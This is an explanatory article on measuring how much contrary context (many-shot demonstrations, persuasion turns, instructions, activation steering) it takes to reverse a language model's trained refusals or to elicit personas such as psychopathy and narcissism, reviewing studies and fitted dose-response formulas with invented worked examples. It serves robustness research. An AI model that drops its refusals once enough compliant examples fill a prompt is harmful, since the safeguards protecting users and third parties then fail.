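# Measuring Disposition Strength by the Amount of Context Needed to Reverse It

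## What it means to measure a trained behavior by the context that reverses it

Training gives language models habits, such as refusing to help with a burglary, answering every question as a cheerful pirate, or stating as fact an event that never happened. Text in the prompt can often reverse such a habit, at least until the conversation ends. Researchers have started to measure how much text this takes, and some treat the amount as a sign of how strongly training instilled the habit.

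Two models can both refuse harmful requests and look identical on an ordinary set of test prompts, yet differ in how much context it takes to reverse the refusal. One might comply after seeing three examples of an assistant complying, while the other keeps refusing until the prompt contains a hundred. It's natural to call the second model's refusal stronger, but "stronger" could mean several things, and the two counts alone don't establish which of them is true.

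The usual word for such a habit is "disposition", which here means a trained tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts. Philosophers' standard example is the tendency of a glass to shatter when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a glass wrapped in packing material. The glass no longer shatters, but on the common view it is as fragile as before, and the packing only masks its fragility. Similarly, a contrary prompt stops the refusals without changing the trained network, and they return when someone deletes the prompt. "Reversing" a disposition in this sense means masking it, not removing it, and the experiment measures how much context that takes.

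Ordinary prompts can't show how strong a disposition is, because a trait that rarely appears by default may appear after an instruction as short as "You are evil", as it did in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025).

### Training and context

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes pretraining as the first stage, in which the model predicts the tokens in a huge collection of text and each round of training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which may contain sample answers for the model to imitate or people's rankings of its answers. It also changes the weights. Most of the dispositions discussed here come from fine-tuning.

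A model can learn from instructions or examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Türkoğlu recalls that the developers of GPT-3, an early large model, left open whether such examples teach a new task or help the model recognize one from its training. This matters for reversal because a model that refuses after fine-tuning was usually pretrained on plenty of compliant text, so contrary examples may only need to elicit a behavior it already has.

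The context dose is the amount of text an experimenter adds to change a behavior. Added text that shows or argues for the opposite of the trained behavior is counter-evidence, which comes in three main kinds.

Demonstrations, also called shots, are example exchanges placed in the prompt. Each shows a user's question and an answer that goes against the trained behavior. They are the easiest kind of context to count and standardize, because the experimenter writes them all in advance and can add one more of the same type.

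Persuasion takes place over several turns of conversation, as a user disagrees, offers reasons, and cites a source. The natural unit of measurement is the turn, though a turn may hold one sentence or a page. The model's replies also become part of the context, so an early concession can make the model easier to persuade later, and two conversations with identical user messages may diverge.

Instructions tell the model outright how to behave, usually in a system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. *Open Character Training* (2025), for instance, tested how deeply a trained persona was ingrained by telling the model to drop it. One sentence may be enough to reverse a behavior, so experimenters who want to vary the strength of the instructions add more statements or make the wording more forceful.

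Numbers of demonstrations, turns of argument and system prompt statements cannot be converted into one another. Ten of one kind may be a different amount of text from ten of another, and each kind affects the model differently.

### The dose-response curve

Pharmacologists use a dose-response curve to plot a drug's effect against the amount given. Here, the curve shows the probability of a behavior at each context dose. It is easiest to follow for the reversed behavior (compliance, in a model trained to refuse), which starts rare and becomes common. An experimenter can get the probability by sampling many answers and counting, or by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to, say, "Yes" and "No". Either way, the curve is usually an average over many test questions, which can hide how individual questions behave. If half of the questions flip outright at four examples and the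 other half at twelve, the curve stays at 50% between four and twelve examples, even though no single question has a 50% probability of the behavior.

Probabilities are awkward for this purpose because they bunch up near zero and one. Log odds spread them out. For a probability p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of one half gives zero, 2% gives about −3.9 and 98% gives about +3.9. The attraction of the scale is that independent pieces of evidence simply add up on it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build their account of prompting on this fact: the model begins with some odds between two ways of behaving, and each example in the prompt shifts the odds toward the way that it illustrates. In the simplest version,

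log odds after n examples = starting log odds + (learning rate in context × n).

The starting log odds are the log odds of the reversed behavior before any counter-evidence. The learning rate in context is how much each added unit of context shifts those log odds. (It is unrelated to the learning rate used in training, which is a step size for changing weights.) The threshold is the dose at which the trained behavior and its opposite are equally likely, so the log odds are zero. From the formula, it equals minus the starting log odds divided by the learning rate in context.

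A curve may also have a ceiling, a level it won't rise above however much context is added. The simple formula has no ceiling short of 100%, so a lower one has to be added separately. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives an equation with separate terms for the initial preference between tasks, the efficiency of learning from examples, and the probability of each example under a task. In that equation, the curve levels off at the probability the model gives to a correct example once it has fully settled on the task, which may be well under 100%. If the ceiling is below 50%, the threshold doesn't exist, because no number of examples will raise the curve to 50%.

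### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model trained to refuse complies with 2% of requests when the prompt contains nothing else, and each demonstration of compliance adds 0.5 to the log odds of compliance.

| Demonstrations | Log odds of complying | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% |
| 1 | −3.4 | 3% |
| 4 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 6 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 7 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 8 | +0.1 | 53% |
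| 12 | +2.1 | 89% |
| 16 | +4.1 | 98% |

The exact threshold is 3.9 divided by 0.5, or 7.8 examples, so the model passes it at the eighth. Each example adds the same 0.5 to the log-odds, but the first raises the probability by about one percentage point and the eighth by more than twelve, so someone who tried only one or two would report that examples hardly matter.

If the model instead complies with 0.1% of requests at the outset and everything else stays the same, its log odds start at −6.9 and it needs fourteen examples. In a test of fifty ordinary prompts, a 2% rate would yield one compliant answer on average and a 0.1% rate would almost always yield none, a difference that is easy to attribute to chance. Two models can therefore look the same on ordinary prompts but have very different starting log odds.

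The constant 0.5 is a simplification, since later examples tend to add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues make the total shift proportional to N raised to the power 1 − α, where N is the number of examples and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. With α = 0.5, the shift grows with the square root of N. The first example still adds 0.5, but four examples together add only 1, and the threshold rises from eight examples to 61. A model whose log odds start twice as far below zero needs four times as many examples, so thresholds of 15 and 60 would reflect a twofold difference in starting log odds.

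If the experimenter had stopped at six examples, the record would show 29% compliance and no reversal. This result is censored, meaning that the test ended before the behavior reversed and only a lower limit on the threshold is known. The accurate entry is "more than six". Recording "six" would understate the model's resistance, and leaving out models that didn't reverse would remove resistant models from the table. Censoring is hard to avoid because prompts have a maximum length and long ones cost money. If neither of two models reverses during the test, their thresholds can't be ranked. Unless the experimenter also reports the shape of the curve, readers can't distinguish a model that would have reversed at the next example from one whose curve had already flattened below one half.

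### What a threshold could be evidence for

The most modest use of a threshold is to describe how robust a behavior is to one kind of context, for example that a model switches after about eight demonstrations of a given sort. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how much text a hostile user would need. To support the description, an experimenter has to say exactly what went into the prompt, repeat the test with other examples in other orders, and compare the result with an equal amount of neutral text, in case length alone disturbs the behavior. The description covers only demonstrations, and a refusal that holds against fifty of them may fail against one well-chosen argument. Similarly, Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, points out that a fragile glass may break when a spoon hits it, when it falls, or when a soprano sings to it, and that no single if-then statement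 captures its fragility.

More is needed to rank dispositions, whether by calling one model's refusal stronger than another's or a model's refusal stronger than its politeness. At the least, both sides need the same kind of dose in the same unit, and few enough censored results that an order exists. They also need dose-response curves of similar shape, which is a formal requirement in laboratories that compare batches of a vaccine or a drug. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, which concerns a component of a combination vaccine, calculated a sample's potency relative to a reference only after confirming that the two curves were parallel, with the ratios of their slopes and upper limits inside set margins. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, on a cancer drug, applies the same condition. When two curves have the same shape on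 a logarithmic dose scale, one sample needs a fixed multiple of the other's dose at every level of effect, so a single ratio describes the difference. When the shapes differ, the ratio depends on the level of effect at which it is measured, and two models may even rank one way by starting log odds and the opposite way by threshold.

Even parallel curves don't necessarily rank models by the strength of their dispositions. Suppose the two models from the beginning both start at 2% and follow the simple formula. The second then needs about 33 times as many examples as the first at every level, so their order never changes. But since they start at the same place, they differ only in how fast they learn in context, about 1.3 per example for the first and 0.04 for the second. Training may have made the second model's refusal hard to shift, or that model may be slow to learn anything from examples.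 We could find out by teaching both models something neutral in the same way, such as an invented labeling scheme. If the second is equally slow there, the hundred examples it needs are little evidence about its refusal.

A ranking by strength alone, with no kind of context specified, would have to hold across kinds of context. Vetter describes a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that fits this case well, on which one thing is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the fully specified situations it could be in. By that standard, a single kind of demonstration samples only a small part of the situations that count.

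The most ambitious use of the threshold is to estimate how much training went into the disposition. An experimenter would first need to calibrate it by training several copies of one model toward the same behavior, each by a different known amount, and checking that more training gives a higher threshold. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) makes this kind of test a minimum requirement for any score that is supposed to reveal training dose. The threshold must also keep rising over the range of interest. If it levels off, moderate and heavy training give the same threshold, and if it rises and then falls, two different amounts of training can give the same threshold. The experimenter must also define "amount", because training can be increased with more examples, more passes over the same examples or larger training steps. Some of the disposition may also have been there since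 pretraining, in which case a high threshold could follow from very little fine-tuning.

There is no reason to expect a fixed number of examples in the prompt to cancel a fixed number in training. Both *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) and *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) report differences in how the two methods generalize. Resistance to reversal may also depend on more than the training aimed at a behavior. In behavioral momentum theory, a psychological theory of reinforcement, *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that how often an animal responds depends on the link between response and reward, while how well the responding survives disruption depends on the total reward available in that setting. Rewards given regardless of what the animal does should then make it respond less often but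 persist more under disruption. If something similar holds for language models, part of a behavior's resistance could come from training that never targeted that behavior.

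## Models trained on an artificial language, then pushed back with examples

Outsiders rarely know how much training went into a commercial model's habits, so they can't check whether the amount of context needed to reverse a habit tracks the amount of training behind it. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on an artificial language, then fine-tuning them by known amounts to favor one part of it. They measured how well examples in the prompt brought back the parts that fine-tuning had suppressed.

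### Text from five sources

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) designed the language to find out why models can learn from examples in a prompt. Five hidden Markov models generate its text. Each is a random generator that moves between internal states with fixed probabilities and outputs a symbol at each step. Only the symbols appear in the text.

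All five generators use the same vocabulary (50 symbols in Arora and colleagues' version) but move between states differently, so a sequence that is common from one may be rare from another. Each document comes from a single generator, picked at random with equal probability, and is not labeled. To predict the next symbol well, a model has to infer from the earlier symbols which generator produced the document.

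Each example in the prompt is a run of three, five, eight or ten symbols from one generator, followed by a separator. The experimenters record the probability that the model gives to the correct last symbol of each run. This probability should rise as runs from the same generator accumulate, much as a chatbot's compliance rises with demonstrations of compliance. The experimenters know every source of the model's training data and how common each one was, whereas nobody can list these for a chatbot.

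Xie and colleagues also found that this kind of learning depends on the training data. When they trained a model on only one generator, extra examples in the prompt made no difference. When they gave a normally trained model examples from five generators that were absent from its training data, it failed to pick up the pattern. At least in models this small, examples seem to select among generators the model has already learned rather than teach it new ones. If so, a suppressed behavior that returns after a few examples must have survived the fine-tuning.

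The same experiments show that a threshold could be noisy. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, and in some settings a model was less accurate with one example than with none. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format lowers accuracy at first.

Arora and colleagues trained their own models using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The smallest had one layer and about 8 million weights, and the largest had 16 layers and 114 million, which is tiny by current standards. When every model trained for the same number of steps, the small ones were undertrained, and those with one or two layers didn't learn from examples in the prompt at all. The main comparison therefore gives every size the same amount of computation, so the smaller models make more passes through the data.

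### The fitted law

Arora and colleagues fit their results with an equation that describes an ideal learner following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The learner starts with a probability for each source. After each example, it raises the probability of the sources that would have predicted the example well and lowers the others. It predicts the next symbol by averaging the sources' predictions, each weighted by its source's current probability.

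The full equation has a term for each of the five sources, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose that fine-tuning has suppressed one source in favor of another, and that all the examples in the prompt come from the suppressed one. After n examples, the probability of the correct symbol is

[ρ · P₊^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ · P₊^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) · P₋^(Kn)].

The prior, ρ, is the probability that the model gives to the suppressed source before it gets any examples. For each example, P₊ is the probability of the correct symbol if the suppressed source is producing the text, and P₋ is its probability if the favored source is. K is the efficiency of learning from examples, and it adjusts for differences in their length and informativeness. At K = 0.5, two examples have the same effect as one at K = 1.

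The two terms in the denominator are the weights of the two sources. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log odds of the suppressed source = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) + K · ln(P₊ / P₋) · n.

This is the straight-line formula again, where the prior sets the starting log odds and K · ln(P₊ / P₋) is the learning rate in context. P₊ is also the ceiling on the probability of the correct symbol. The log odds are about which source is producing the text, not whether the model gets the symbol right, so at even odds the probability of the correct symbol is halfway between P₋ and P₊.

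If P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.3 and K = 1, each example triples the odds of the suppressed source, adding ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log odds.

| Examples | Suppressed source, prior 1% | Correct symbol, prior 1% | Suppressed source, prior 0.01% | Correct symbol, prior 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 0.01% | 30% |
| 2 | 8% | 35% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 57% | 0.8% | 30% |
| 5 | 71% | 73% | 2% | 31% |
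| 8 | 99% | 89% | 40% | 54% |
| 9 | 99% | 90% | 66% | 70% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 90% | 98% | 89% |

With a prior of 1%, the suppressed source passes even odds at the fifth example, and with a prior of 0.01%, at the ninth. Fine-tuning that cut the prior from 1% to 0.01% would therefore roughly double the threshold, from 4.2 to 8.4 examples before rounding. Another hundredfold cut would add only about four more.

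The efficiency K matters much more. Cutting K from 1 to 0.1 multiplies both thresholds by ten, to 42 and 84 examples. A count of nine examples could come from a prior of 0.01% with K = 1, or from a prior of 1% with K = 0.5. The whole curve can distinguish these cases if it includes enough of the flat stretch at the bottom and the plateau at the top.

Before this equation was introduced, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) described a model as a weighted mixture and used that idea to prove that, under certain assumptions, enough context can bring back any behavior that training has made rare but not removed.

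### How the prior changed with the amount of fine-tuning

To suppress four of the five sources, Arora and colleagues continued training on text from the remaining one. This fine-tuning ranged from 1% to 100% of a pretraining budget of five epochs, or passes through the data. They then tested each model with examples from every source and refit the equation to see which terms had changed.

The models without fine-tuning can be used to check the method, because all five sources were equally common in pretraining and each should therefore have a prior of 20%. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, and closer to equal when the examples were longer. K was higher for longer examples, which makes sense if they contain more evidence. It was also higher for models with more layers.

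Fine-tuning changed the priors first. Fairly small amounts shifted them strongly while leaving the per-example probabilities about the same, so a model could still predict a disfavored source once enough examples had pointed to it. The prior didn't decline steadily with more fine-tuning, however. It shifted abruptly once the fine-tuning passed a certain amount, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point. (Undertraining of the small models exaggerated this effect of size when all sizes trained for equal numbers of steps.)

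If the prior changes little on either side of this jump, a threshold can show which side a model is on but not much more about its training. A calibration for one model size also wouldn't apply to another. The larger model needs more fine-tuning to lower its prior, and it has a higher K. Both differences should make it reverse sooner than the smaller model after identical fine-tuning. Someone with only the thresholds might conclude that the smaller model had been trained more heavily.

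Arora and colleagues got messier results with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. DPO makes the preferred text more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the original model. The preferred text came from the favored source and the rejected text from one of the other four. The amounts were smaller, from 0.1% to 10% of the same budget.

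DPO changed the per-example probabilities of all the sources as well as their priors, and it even lowered those of the favored source. This can happen because DPO optimizes only the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts. If the preferred text falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the rejected text from 0.9 to 0.2, the gap widens even though the model gets worse at predicting both. The curves also changed shape, and every equation Arora and colleagues tried fit them less well as DPO went on.

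A high threshold after DPO may therefore reflect damage to the model's knowledge of the suppressed source as well as a lower prior. In the worked example, lowering P₊ from 0.9 to 0.45 while keeping the prior at 1% would raise the threshold from five examples to twelve, a larger increase than cutting the prior a hundredfold would cause.

### Llama 3.1 8B with and without instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that findings on such a simple language may not carry over to models trained on natural text. They therefore applied the same equation to public models, including the Base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has only been pretrained, and the Instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions.

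Two of the datasets measure capabilities, one with true-or-false factual claims and the other with multiple-choice logic problems. Three others measure the personality traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy by asking whether a statement is something the model would say. For each model and dataset, the experimenters built 50 prompts and filled each with as many answered questions as would fit. They discarded the last tenth of each prompt because many models get worse near the limit of their context.

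On the personality questions, Instruct started with lower priors than Base for the undesirable traits, but with enough examples, the fitted probability of the undesirable pattern rose until it leveled off in both models. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but not the knowledge of them, perhaps because it uses much less computation than pretraining.

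The lower priors fit that conclusion, but the other fitted values fit it less well. Below, each trait has a range of per-example probabilities because the equation covers two patterns of answers.

| Dataset | K, Base | K, Instruct | Per-example probability, Base | Per-example probability, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logic problems | 0.03 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
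| Machiavellianism | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

Instruction tuning changed more than just the prior, which alone would have left the two models with similar values of K and similar per-example probabilities. The ceiling on the personality questions rises from around 0.6 for Base to nearly 1 for Instruct. Instruct starts further from the undesirable answers, but according to the fit, it would eventually continue a pattern of narcissistic answers almost every time, whereas Base would do so only 53% to 62% of the time however many examples it got.

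K is lower for Instruct on all three traits, by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2. A lower K doesn't necessarily mean that Instruct learns more slowly from examples, because the learning rate in context also depends on the ratio of P₊ to P₋, and Instruct has a higher P₊. For Machiavellianism, if P₋ were 0.38 for Base and 0.3 for Instruct (invented values), both models would learn at about 0.08 per example.

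K is also hard to estimate when a curve is nearly flat, which probably explains the very large difference on the logic problems. Base's score of 0.23 is about what guessing among the four options would achieve, so the examples hardly changed its answers and there was little learning to measure.

### Other curves that fit about as well

The prior and K come from fitting the Bayesian equation, but Arora and colleagues found that other curves fit about as well. They compared the equation with a power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples. They measured error as the root-mean-square error divided by the average of the actual probabilities, so 0.03 means a typical miss of 3% of the average.

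| Curve | Pretrained models, whole curve | Pretrained models, predicted from first 5% | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Seven public models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.164 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.168 |

The Bayesian equation has a clear advantage only in prediction, where the experimenters fit each curve to the first 5% of the examples and tested it on the rest. Only a simplified version has this advantage. It gives all the wrong sources the same per-example probability, so it has 16 adjustable numbers for five sources. The full version has 31, and its error in the same test was 0.182, the highest of all.

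On the public models, the logistic curve fit slightly better than the Bayesian equation, and the difference was statistically significant. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian equation had the largest error of the four on each of the three personality traits, though all those errors were below 2.5%. Arora and colleagues therefore describe their results as compatible with Bayesian learning and don't claim to have proved that language models work this way. The fitted prior usefully describes where a curve starts, but a good fit isn't evidence that the network stores such a number.

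The choice of curve also changes what a threshold means. In the power law,

average of −ln p after n examples = C · n^(−α) + a constant floor,

where p is the probability of the behavior that the examples demonstrate. If the floor is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line. C, the intercept, sets its height and equals the average of −ln p after one example. The exponent α determines how steeply the line falls, which makes it the counterpart of a learning rate. Anil and colleagues (2024), who proposed this law for examples that work against safety training, found that post-training raised the intercept, the starting barrier, but left the exponent unchanged.

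If further training doubles the starting barrier, as when a probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, the threshold about doubles under the Bayesian equation. Under a power law with no floor, it quadruples if α = 0.5 and rises sixteenfold if α = 0.25. Two curves with nearly the same error can therefore give very different estimates of how much protection the extra training added, especially if the test stopped well short of reversal.

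The evidence for Bayesian learning is better in experiments where researchers can calculate the ideal answer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer with enough pretraining on a known mixture of tasks matched the ideal learner almost exactly. However, *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem about hidden Markov models holds under specific assumptions and doesn't establish that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference.

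Coin flips are a middle ground because ordinary language models can predict them and the correct calculation is simple. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several public models, including both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a series of flips from a biased coin and recorded the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip. All the models initially favored heads. Three flips noticeably improved their predictions, but even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's actual probability of heads. Most of the remaining error came from the initial bias rather than from how the models used the evidence, which gives some support for treating the prior and the learning rate as separate quantities.

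Gupta and colleagues also tried a coin that switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through a series of 100 flips. The models' predictions closely followed Bayes' rule only if older flips counted for less than recent ones. If examples of a behavior lose weight in the same way, the simple equation overestimates the effect of a long prompt. For instance, if each new example reduced the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth, the total evidence could never exceed five examples' worth, or about 5.5 in log odds in the worked example. A model with a prior of 1% would then need nine examples instead of five, and one with a prior of 0.01% would never reverse. The diminishing returns that Bigelow and colleagues assume would only delay the reversal, because the total evidence in their formula keeps growing.

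## Predicting how many examples change a model's answers to personality questions

Bigelow and colleagues applied the Bayesian approach, previously used with artificial languages, to ordinary chat models. They filled prompts with examples of someone answering personality questions the way a psychopath would, for instance, and derived a formula for how many examples it takes for a model to start answering the same way. They also altered the models' internal activations directly, which gives a second way to express how far a model is from changing its answers. They released the work in November 2025, revised it in March 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

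### The questions, traits and models

The questions come from a collection that Anthropic published in 2022. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes it as 135 categories of behavior with 1,000 statements each. One statement for agreeableness is "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect". Bigelow and colleagues ask the model whether each statement is something it would say, and it answers Yes or No. Yes fits the trait for half of the statements and No fits it for the rest, so a model can't imitate the trait just by learning to say Yes.

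The main experiments cover five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which Arora and colleagues also used, plus moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues chose traits that models rarely show by default but that they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. This choice makes the whole dose-response curve visible but leaves out dispositions that examples can't reverse, so the results don't show how well the formula would work on very strong dispositions.

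Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 demonstrations, all with answers that fit the trait, followed by a new question. The experimenters recorded the probabilities the model gave to Yes and No. They tested 25 different numbers of demonstrations and averaged the results over 100 random sequences for each number. The main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B (B stands for billions of weights).

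The experimenters combined these prompts with activation steering, which adds a vector to a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at one of its layers. To make the vector, they averaged the activations for questions followed by the answer that fits the trait, then subtracted the average for the same questions followed by the opposite answer. They multiplied the vector by a steering strength, m, before adding it, so a negative m pushes the model away from the trait. Steering worked in only one layer or a few, so they first searched for the most effective one, which was layer 12 in Llama, 14 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma.

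### From Bayes' rule to a threshold

In the derivation, the model either is or isn't answering as the target persona. As in the earlier formulas, the log odds between these two possibilities are the starting log odds plus the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues measure that evidence by counting the answers in the prompt that conflict with each possibility. All N answers fit the persona, so none conflict with the first possibility and all conflict with the second. The evidence should therefore grow in proportion to N, as in the straight-line formula.

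Because later examples add less in practice, Bigelow and colleagues discount this evidence using the power law, in which −ln p for the nth example falls toward a floor as A/n^α, where A is a constant. If α lies between 0 and 1, the first N of these terms add up to approximately A/(1 − α) times N^(1−α). Writing γ for the constant in front, they get

evidence from N examples = γN^(1−α).

An ideal learner using Bayes' rule would give the hundredth independent example as much weight as the first. The discount on later examples therefore doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and it describes how models behave without explaining why.

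The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction among its activations, and that distance along that direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. If the log odds of the persona rise linearly with that distance, adding the steering vector m times raises them by a·m, where a is the effect of adding it once. Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the model's prior and the examples as evidence because this shift is the same whatever the prompt contains, though the formula gives the same total whatever the two terms are called.

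Altogether,

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the starting log odds without steering. At the threshold, the log odds are zero, so γN^(1−α) must equal −(a·m + b). Dividing by γ and raising both sides to the power 1/(1 − α) gives the threshold:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

This works only when a·m + b is negative. If it is positive, the model favors the persona even without examples, so there is no opposing disposition to reverse.

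With the invented values γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, N examples add 0.8√N to the log odds. Without steering, a model with b = −4 reaches even odds at (4/0.8)² = 25 examples, and a model with b = −8 at (8/0.8)² = 100. Steering that adds 2 to the first model's log odds halves its barrier (the distance below zero) and lowers its threshold to (2/0.8)², or about 6 examples.

| Examples | b = −4 | b = −8 | b = −4, steering adds 2 |
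|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03% | 12% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.2% | 40% |
| 9 | 17% | 0.4% | 60% |
| 16 | 31% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 25 | 50% | 2% | 88% |
| 49 | 83% | 8% | 97% |
| 100 | 98% | 50% | 99.8% |

The model with b = −8 needs 25 examples to get to where the model with b = −4 starts, and another 75 to reach even odds.

Small errors in α change the predicted threshold a great deal because α is in the exponent. If the other values stay the same, the threshold of 25 drops to 15 at α = 0.4 and rises to 56 at α = 0.6. An experimenter who estimates α from a short stretch of the curve could easily be wrong by that much.

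### How well the formula predicted behavior

For each combination of model and trait, Bigelow and colleagues fit the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 averages, one for each pairing of 25 context doses with 29 steering strengths. To test the fit, they left out two or three neighboring steering strengths at a time, fit the formula to the rest, and predicted the data they had left out.

| Model | Correlation for behavior | Correlation for thresholds |
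|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These correlations are very high for a formula with four adjustable numbers, and they support the claim that examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale. But the test is easier than it may sound, because when the experimenters left out the unsteered curve, for example, they still fitted the formula to complete curves, up to 128 examples, from slightly steered models. They didn't use the first few examples to predict when a model would reverse, which is what someone with a censored result needs to know. Arora and colleagues' predictions from the first 5% of the examples come closer to that. The experimenters also didn't predict the threshold for a trait or model they hadn't measured, since each combination gets its own four numbers.

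A correlation also misses some errors, since it would be perfect even if every predicted threshold were twice the real one. And the experimenters created much of the variation that the formula had to predict, because they used steering to move the thresholds.

The formula also fits averages better than individual results, and averaging can distort the quantities it is meant to measure. Suppose half of the questions start with log odds of −4 and the other half with log odds of 0. The average log odds are −2, but the average probability is about 26%, which corresponds to log odds of −1.05. If steering then adds 2 to the log odds of every question, the average probability becomes 50%, and its log odds rise by only 1.05. Someone who saw only the average probabilities would underestimate both the barrier and the effect of steering by about half. Two models with different mixtures of easy and hard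 questions could therefore get different values of b for reasons that have little to do with the overall strength of the disposition.

The formula also worked on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, again with a correlation of 0.98. This model needed only a few examples to adopt the personas, whereas the smaller ones often needed more. Its lower threshold may mean that it resists psychopathic answers less, or only that it learns faster from examples, as the larger models did with Arora and colleagues' artificial language. All four models are small or old by current standards. If thresholds keep shrinking as models improve, the number of examples will become a coarse measure, because it will be hard to distinguish a disposition that reverses after two examples from one that reverses after three.

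### Why some traits take more examples than others

Llama 3.1 8B needed more examples to adopt narcissism than to adopt any of the other four traits. Steering at low strengths also affected narcissism less than the other traits. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that both results may occur because the narcissism questions carry a weaker signal of the persona, so each example or unit of steering moves the model less. If so, the larger number of examples doesn't show that training suppressed narcissism most firmly. Arora and colleagues' fits for the same model are consistent with a weaker signal, because narcissism had the lowest efficiency of learning, K, of their three personality traits.

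In the formula, a weak signal lowers γ but does not change b, so the threshold for narcissism may be high because the examples are uninformative rather than because the model is strongly averse to it.

Bigelow and colleagues also tested traits that models already tend to show, such as openness. The formula did less well here, with a correlation of 0.87, and in some cases the curve rose more sharply or leveled off sooner than predicted. Steering still changed the answers roughly as expected. These dispositions are harder to measure by reversal, because examples of openness make an already open model more open. To find the threshold for losing the trait, the experimenter would have to fill the prompt with closed-minded answers, and the model might not learn in context at the same rate in both directions.

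A test without personas used sentences from financial news, each with one of three sentiment labels. The experimenters switched the labels according to a fixed rule, so the model had to give a label that would normally be wrong. The steering vector pointed from the ordinary labeling toward the switched one. The formula predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.96, but the models needed far more examples to adopt the switched labels than to adopt a persona.

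A persona such as the psychopath probably appears often in pretraining text, so the examples may only need to elicit it. A scheme that consistently mislabels financial news is much rarer, and the model may have to learn it from the prompt. The high threshold for financial news could then reflect the difficulty of the new behavior as much as the strength of the old one. This is a problem for comparisons between traits generally, since the number of examples needed depends on both behaviors.

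### Steering as a second scale

Steering can be used to measure the barrier without relying on how well a model learns from examples. With no examples in the prompt, the log odds are a·m + b, which reach zero at a steering strength of −b/a. Unlike the number of examples needed, this steering strength is proportional to the barrier. If a = 2, doubling the barrier from 4 to 8 doubles the steering strength needed from 2 to 4, but raises the number of examples needed from 25 to 100.

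Using both scales can help to explain a high threshold. The table below compares four invented models, all with α = 0.5.

| Model | b | γ | a | Examples to reach even odds | Steering to reach even odds | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4 | 0.8 | 2 | 25 | 2 | 2% |
| Higher barrier | −8 | 0.8 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 0.03% |
| Learns less from examples | −4 | 0.4 | 2 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
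| Responds less to examples and steering | −4 | 0.4 | 1 | 100 | 4 | 2% |

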